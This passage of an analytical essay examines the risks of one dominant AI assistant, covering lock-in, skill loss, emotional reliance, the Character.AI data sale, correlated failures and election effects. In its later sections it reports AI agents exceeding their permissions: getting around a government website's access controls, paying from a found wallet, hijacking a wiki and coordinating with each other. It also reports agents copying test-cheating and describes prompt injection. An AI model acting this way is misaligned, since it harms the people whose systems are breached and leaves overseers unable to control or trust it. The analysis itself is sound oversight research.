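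The user also has to guess whether the rival will still be better in eight months, which is difficult in a market that changes so quickly. Many people will sensibly stay with a slightly worse assistant, and its provider can take advantage of this. If the user values an hour at $15, switching costs $300. Over two years, the current provider could charge $12.50 a month more than an equally good rival before the user gained anything by leaving. Alternatively, it could keep its price the same and recommend products whose sellers pay it a commission.

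People can avoid much of the difficulty of switching assistants by moving gradually. Someone might give a rival assistant only new tasks, such as planning one holiday, and connect more accounts if it does well.

Some setup time is normal when people switch assistants. A new accountant also needs a client's records, and nobody blames the old one for having learned them. A company harms users when it makes leaving harder than necessary, or waits until they have settled in and then worsens the terms. Redactions hide how OpenAI planned to build its "moats" in 2025, so outsiders cannot tell whether memory was meant to be one.

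### Habit

A habit is something a person does in a familiar situation without deciding to. Habit helps explain why people keep default search engines, but there is much less evidence about assistants.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which a team from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and this hardly changed from week to week. Most did roughly what the researchers asked and showed no sign of wanting more, though one averaged almost 28 minutes a day. Participants were paid to complete a daily task, however, so they may not have behaved like ordinary users.

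Design did affect the time people spent. Participants assigned to an expressive voice averaged 6.16 minutes, compared with 4.35 for those who typed. Speech may be slower than reading, so the extra time doesn't necessarily mean that the voice was harder to stop using.

Stronger evidence comes from social media. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users and paid some of them to use apps such as Facebook and Instagram less for three weeks. Those users continued to use the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that earlier use had increased later use. People who received a tool for limiting their own screen time used it. *Digital Addiction* estimates that self-control problems caused 31 percent of social media use.

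That figure may not carry over to assistants, because a request to book a dentist has an end, unlike a feed. But the experiment suggests a good test of harm, which is whether people would use the product less if they could. Opening ChatGPT first every morning is harmless by that test for most people. The habit may still hurt competition, because someone who never considers another assistant will not notice when a better one appears.

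### Loss of skill

Three studies give the clearest evidence that relying on AI can weaken skills.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent worse on an exam that everyone took without help immediately afterwards. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this harm.

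Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar result among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those who could not, and they were not significantly faster. People who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so they may already have been keener to learn.

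Students and programmers in these two experiments failed to learn something new. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether 19 experienced doctors in Poland had lost an existing skill, finding bowel growths that can become cancer. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients before their clinics introduced an AI system that highlights them, and in 22.4 percent when they worked without the system afterwards. The researchers did not assign the system at random, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop.

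None of these studies followed people over several years as they used a general assistant for everyday tasks. A mathematics exam held in the same class session as the practice cannot show what happens to people who stop comparing prices or planning journeys for a decade.

Losing a skill also ties people to one company less than an assistant's memory of them does. Someone who has forgotten how to write a formal complaint needs an assistant, but any competent one can write it.

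Much of this loss of skill is acceptable. Few people regret that calculators made them worse at long division. The loss becomes unacceptable when a person still needs the skill in an emergency, as those doctors would if the system failed, or to check the assistant's work. For example, an assistant can more easily steer someone towards an expensive kettle if they no longer know what a good one costs.

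### Emotional reliance

Fang and colleagues designed their trial mainly to study emotional effects. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining a way of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything the participant liked). At the start and end, participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life.

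People who used either voice finished slightly less emotionally dependent than those who typed, by at most about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but slightly less dependent.

Time spent had a clearer link with the outcomes. People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and spent less time with others. But the researchers did not randomly assign how much people used it, and lonely people may turn to a chatbot more. The comparisons the team registered in advance were those of voices and topics, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

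Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from that of holidays or the season. Four weeks is also a short time for an attachment to form, and average emotional dependence started low, at 1.45 out of 5.

Fang and colleagues found that, among heavy chatbot users, impersonal conversations were associated with more emotional dependence than open-ended ones. This is relevant to a super-assistant because it suggests that people can feel they need a product even if it doesn't pose as a friend. The researchers suggest that these users may be relying on the chatbot to make their decisions, but they did not test this.

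Other studies found benefits or no clear effect. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a companion chatbot, and on four of seven days they were significantly less lonely than a control group. This is good evidence of short-term relief, but the sessions could still do harm over a year if they replaced friendships. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no direct link between session length and loneliness. Heavier users had fewer friends and acquaintances, but the researchers could not tell which came first. Randomly assigning some people to go without a chatbot for six months would help settle this.

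Comfort from an assistant becomes harmful when it crowds out relationships that the person values more, or when a company uses the attachment to sell things or to stop people leaving. The comfort is not harmful in itself, and people also find comfort in novels, pets and radio presenters.

### Real people as competitors

The Decoder reported that OpenAI's strategy document included real people among ChatGPT's competitors. Whether this hurts anyone depends on which human interactions ChatGPT replaces. Few people would miss a half-hour call to an insurance company, but a widower who stops phoning his sister because ChatGPT is always available has lost something, even if he enjoys talking to ChatGPT.

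OpenAI has since said, in *What We're Optimizing ChatGPT For* (August 2025), that it does not want to maximize the time people spend and cares more about whether they did what they came to do. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it said it does track whether people come back each day, week or month, which is consistent with the strategy document's aim of more daily use. A company that aims for daily returns still has a reason to build a habit, even if each visit lasts only two minutes.

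In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was around 1.2 million people. The company said it had trained its model to encourage relationships with other people and that it would test new models for emotional reliance before release.

These are sensible measures, but OpenAI defined attachment and did the counting itself. It also made its promise about time before it began selling ads in February 2026, and it can show more ads in a longer conversation.

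### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI let people talk with chatbots that played fictional characters, friends and romantic partners. Its bankruptcy in October 2026 shows what can happen to people who depend on a provider that fails.

Character.AI had settled lawsuits from families who accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide, and it spent far more on running the service than it earned. The court allowed an auction, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On December 2 Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for less than three weeks, had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million. A judge had made Character.AI reveal that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind the buyer, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

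Character.AI's bankruptcy sale includes its users' data, including chat logs, locations and risk scores (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*). Attorneys general from 42 states opposed the sale, counting more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them minors'. Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that a chatbot posing as a therapist had promised a tester that anything shared would stay "just between you and me".

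Character.AI replies in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that this "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It says the buyer will keep the service running and needs the data so that people can keep their characters and conversations. It will not transfer the accounts of under-18s, but it can exclude only the minors it can identify.

If Character.AI closed, its users would keep their privacy but could lose a character they had talked to every day for two years. Users who rely on a character emotionally may want their data transferred, while those who left long ago probably do not. The company could respect both wishes by transferring only the accounts of people who agreed, but the platform would then be worth less to a buyer and its creditors would receive less.

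American law did not settle the matter in the users' favor. The Justice Department's bankruptcy official and many of the states asked for an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. The judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. The court will hold a hearing on December 7 and 8 to decide whether to approve the sale, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

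If a super-assistant failed, its buyer could acquire users' conversations and years of information from their email and calendars. The buyer could also inherit the trust those users had placed in a different company.

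## The risks of one system acting for very many people

An assistant that acts for hundreds of millions of people could harm all of them on the same day, along with the banks, shops and public offices that have to deal with the consequences.

An error, a successful attack or a deliberate change by the owner could affect many people at once if they all act through one model, and therefore share its faults, and that model has wide permissions, such as access to email, files and payment cards. This could happen even if they use different brands of assistant, because several companies can build assistants on the same model.

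The first premise is largely true already, because so many people use ChatGPT. Roughly a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, according to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). But people who use the same product do not always use the same model, so a fault in the weaker Gemini model that free users get might not affect subscribers.

### How a shared fault differs from many separate ones

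Suppose a million people ask an assistant to file their tax returns, and each return has a 1 percent chance of containing a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the expected number of returns with mistakes is 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000. The standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100, so the number will almost always fall between 9,700 and 10,300, a range narrow enough for a tax office to plan for.

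If a million tax returns each have an independent 1 percent chance of error, about 10,000 will be wrong each year. If one assistant prepares them all and has a 1 percent chance each year of misreading a tax rule in the same way for everybody, the average is still 10,000 a year, but the tax office receives a million bad returns in about one year out of 100 and none in the others. An average error rate cannot distinguish the two situations. The risk also grows with the number of tasks. If the assistant does 100 kinds of task, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a shared fault, the chance that at least one fails for everybody is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent.

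One advantage of shared faults is that a million identical mistakes are easier to notice than 10,000 different ones, and the company can correct the model once for everybody. This helps if people can undo the damage, as they usually can with a mistake on a tax return, but much less if the assistant has sent a million private documents to the wrong people.

Ordinary software has already failed many people at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

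An assistant's faults usually affect users less uniformly than a bad update does, because its answers depend on who is asking and how. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that researchers have found such variation in what chatbots tell voters. Most real faults therefore fall between the two tax examples.

### Attacks on agents and agents that exceed their permissions

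An assistant without permissions can give bad advice but cannot act on it. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT agent in July 2025, Sam Altman warned of the risks of giving it more permissions. The OECD's *OpenAI CEO Warns of ChatGPT Agent Data Disclosure Risks* (2025) lists unauthorized disclosure of data among the possible harms.

One danger is prompt injection, which means misleading an assistant with hidden instructions. It is hard to prevent because a language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it is reading as text. The OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025) reports that such weaknesses in OpenAI's systems may never be fully fixed.

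A text that fools one copy of an assistant has a good chance of fooling the others, whereas a fraudster who fools one human secretary has to start again with the next. The attacker still has to put the text in front of many users, perhaps through a popular website or a mass email. Once the assistant's maker knows about the trick, it can block it for everyone, so the damage depends heavily on how quickly the maker finds out.

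OpenAI has often been slow to find out what its agents did. By October 16, 2026, it had published 19 cases of agents taking actions it had not authorized. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one case, an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet online and made a payment from it. The written reasoning of both models included doubts about whether to go ahead.

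The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects that training encouraged such behavior. Automated graders score a model's work during training, and if a grader misses a cheat, it rewards the model and makes it more likely to repeat the cheat. The hospital case fits this explanation, since the grader marked some of the agent's responses as correct.

Some incidents involved many agents at once. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Independent researchers then found at least 12 more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had taken unauthorized actions, including posting messages to communicate with each other (Nolan, 2026).

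The best-documented case is a breach of an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into the site and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review of billions of agent runs |
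| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address that the agency uses for tip-offs from the public |
| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness in its site |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. But 83 days passed between the breach and the email, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after that.

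This agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so we cannot infer from this case how often ChatGPT exceeds its permissions. The case is better evidence of how quickly OpenAI detects problems. If OpenAI took almost two months to notice that an agent had broken into a government website, it might also be slow to notice a subtler fault in millions of mailboxes. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all such training and testing, and no longer lets models use the live internet during that work.

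### What happens when the owner changes the answers

The owner of an assistant can also deliberately change what it tells everybody. Google did this during a study by the States United Democracy Center, an American group that works on elections. The study tested ChatGPT and Google's AI with the kinds of questions that voters ask. The group's report, *AI and Elections*, says that around February 2, 2026, Google's AI began to return lists of links instead of written summaries, especially for questions about elections. The lists offered no guidance and did not consistently recommend official state websites.

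The change may have been sensible, since a link is less likely than a summary to contain an invented deadline. When the researchers asked Google's AI for the reason, its answer included both accuracy and making money, but a model's account of its maker's motives is weak evidence. Whatever the reason, one company's decision changed what many voters saw nine months before the midterm elections.

AI systems already often give poor answers about elections. ChatGPT and Google's AI connected voters with authoritative information less than half the time, according to States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings*. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that when the company Forum AI tested four chatbots, nearly 36 percent of their answers about elections contained a factual error. These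 rates do not measure how many of the errors were the same for every user.

Central control also makes improvement quick. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reports that by October 20, ChatGPT was giving American users information on registration, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, which compiles it with election officials. This should remove many separate errors, but if Democracy Works records a deadline incorrectly, ChatGPT could repeat the error to everyone who asks.

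A slant in how an assistant describes the candidates would be harder to notice than an error about a deadline, which is easy to check. The slant would also push everybody in the same direction. Suppose one in eight voters consults an assistant and it changes the minds of 4 percent of them, all in favor of one of two candidates. Then half a percent of voters switch sides, and the gap between the candidates moves by one percentage point. If the assistant instead pushed people in random directions, most of these changes would cancel out.

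*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimates that 13 percent of eligible UK voters used chatbots for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 election. The institute also ran randomized trials in which 2,858 people researched subjects such as immigration and vaccines with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true claims and fewer false ones, and they improved by almost the same amount. This held even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive.

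The experiment by Salvi and colleagues measured something different from the British trials, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In that experiment, a persuasive chatbot led 61 percent of people to choose a sponsored book, a choice with little at stake. The British trials tested beliefs about facts, on subjects where many people already had opinions. Voting for an unfamiliar candidate in a local election may be more like choosing a book. The British sessions were also short, and the institute notes that models are becoming more persuasive.

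The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that before a school board election, David Rand, who studies AI persuasion at Cornell University, gave an AI an hour-long video of a candidates' forum and asked who best matched his values. Friends who knew more about local politics agreed with the reasoning behind his choices. Rand cautions that AI tends to mirror its users' biases. Mirroring may make people too sure of their views, but it is less likely to move an entire electorate one way than a slant that is the same for every user.

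### Whether several assistants would be safer

If people divided their tasks among several companies' assistants, one company's mistake would affect fewer people. This would help less if the assistants failed for the same reasons. The table uses an assumed failure rate of 1 percent per task for each assistant.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one assistant fails | Chance that all users are affected |
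|---|---|---|
| One assistant | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| Five assistants with independent faults | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Five assistants, with a tenth of each one's risk from a common cause | 4.5% | About 1 in 1,000 |

A system of five assistants has failures more often than a single assistant, but each failure usually affects only a fifth of the users. A fairly small chance of a fault shared by all five makes a total failure about ten million times as likely as it would be if their faults were independent, though still only a tenth as likely as with a single assistant.

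Models from different companies make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made the same errors somewhat more often. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them, so competition to build better models may make assistants more alike.

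Similar training data could explain much of this agreement. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, since good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others. The models may therefore share fewer faults than the 60 percent figure suggests, though they probably share some.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If every employer had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent. Careful human recruiters would also agree about some weak applicants, so the models' shared errors do not explain the whole difference. Still, a small shop could be passed over in a similar way if every assistant ranked it low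 for the same bad reason.

Agents can also pick up bad behavior from each other while they work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. Their instructions forbade cheating, and they could report the test instead. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work.

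Cheating spread among the agents even when it was caught. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheating attempts, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the rejected work went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Shopping agents from different companies might likewise copy a false claim that had won another agent a discount.

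The same experiments give a good reason to use different models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also kept cheating in the networks to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent when those agents stayed silent. A mixture of models could slow the spread if some of them resisted and warned the others. Vaid did not test this directly, since every agent in the networks ran on the same OpenAI model. All the tasks were also programming problems.

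### Losing influence without a sudden failure

Some researchers worry more about a slow loss of control than about a sudden failure. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and content. That reason would weaken if AI did most of the work and most tax revenue came from companies' AI profits.

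Competition would drive the change, because a company that kept people making its decisions could lose to one that let AI make them. The losses would also reinforce each other. Companies that grew rich from AI could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for voters to protect their jobs. Eventually people might be unable to command resources or influence what happens to them. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, so Kulveit and colleagues do not think it is enough to make each system do what its designer intends.

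An assistant that buys the shoes its user asked for takes little power from that user, whose money and wishes still determine which shoes sell. The argument has more force if people tell their assistants to buy whatever the household needs and vote for whoever the assistant suggests. They would keep their formal rights, but the assistants' makers would have much more influence over how people used those rights. Even then, the most serious part of the argument depends on AI replacing most human work, which a shopping and email assistant does not do by itself.

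*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that the scenarios assume technological progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may not hold. After a failure that affected millions of people, governments could restrict assistants, or users could take back some of their decisions. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people might notice the problem and still find it hard to coordinate, since each company and country would lose by acting alone.

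In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler argued that very capable AI could instead take the form of many separate services, each with a limited task, and that developers could use such services to automate even the building of new ones. People could then get help with almost anything without handing everything to one general agent that pursues its own long-term goals.

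Such services, like the specialized agents that Google and Microsoft offer, would limit the damage from many failures because each would have access to less. But they are separate only if they have separate permissions and do not all depend on one model. Someone also has to pass information between them, as Apple does inside Siri, and whoever does this has much of the influence that a single assistant would have.

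### What would show that OpenAI opposes concentrated power

OpenAI (2026) promised in its public policy agenda to resist AI's potential "to consolidate power in the hands of the few". It also wants to keep its systems from "unduly recommending or ranking candidates". In their plan of June 2026, Altman and Pachocki say they want everyone to have AI, which they compare to the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s.

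A power company can cut off a town, but it can't influence what people read, as OpenAI could through an assistant. Even if OpenAI gave every person on Earth an assistant, it could still change all the assistants overnight. Wide access would therefore be poor evidence that OpenAI had kept its promise, and limits on what the company can do alone would be better evidence.

| Evidence that would count | Record so far |
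|---|---|
| OpenAI tells those affected about serious incidents within days | It took 83 days in the Medicare case |
| Users can leave and take everything with them | They can export their chats as a file, but have to ask ChatGPT to list its memories |
| OpenAI does not buy exclusive places on phones | It denies xAI's allegation that its agreement with Apple was exclusive |
| Outsiders can test its answers for political bias before and after each update | Researchers can question the public product; OpenAI controls the instructions and records behind it |
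| An outside body can make OpenAI slow down | Altman and Pachocki support an international organization with this role |

OpenAI also supports laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI companies to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it wants a federal law that would override state rules on the same risks. A strict federal law would limit OpenAI more firmly than three states can, while a weak one would remove limits the company now says it supports.
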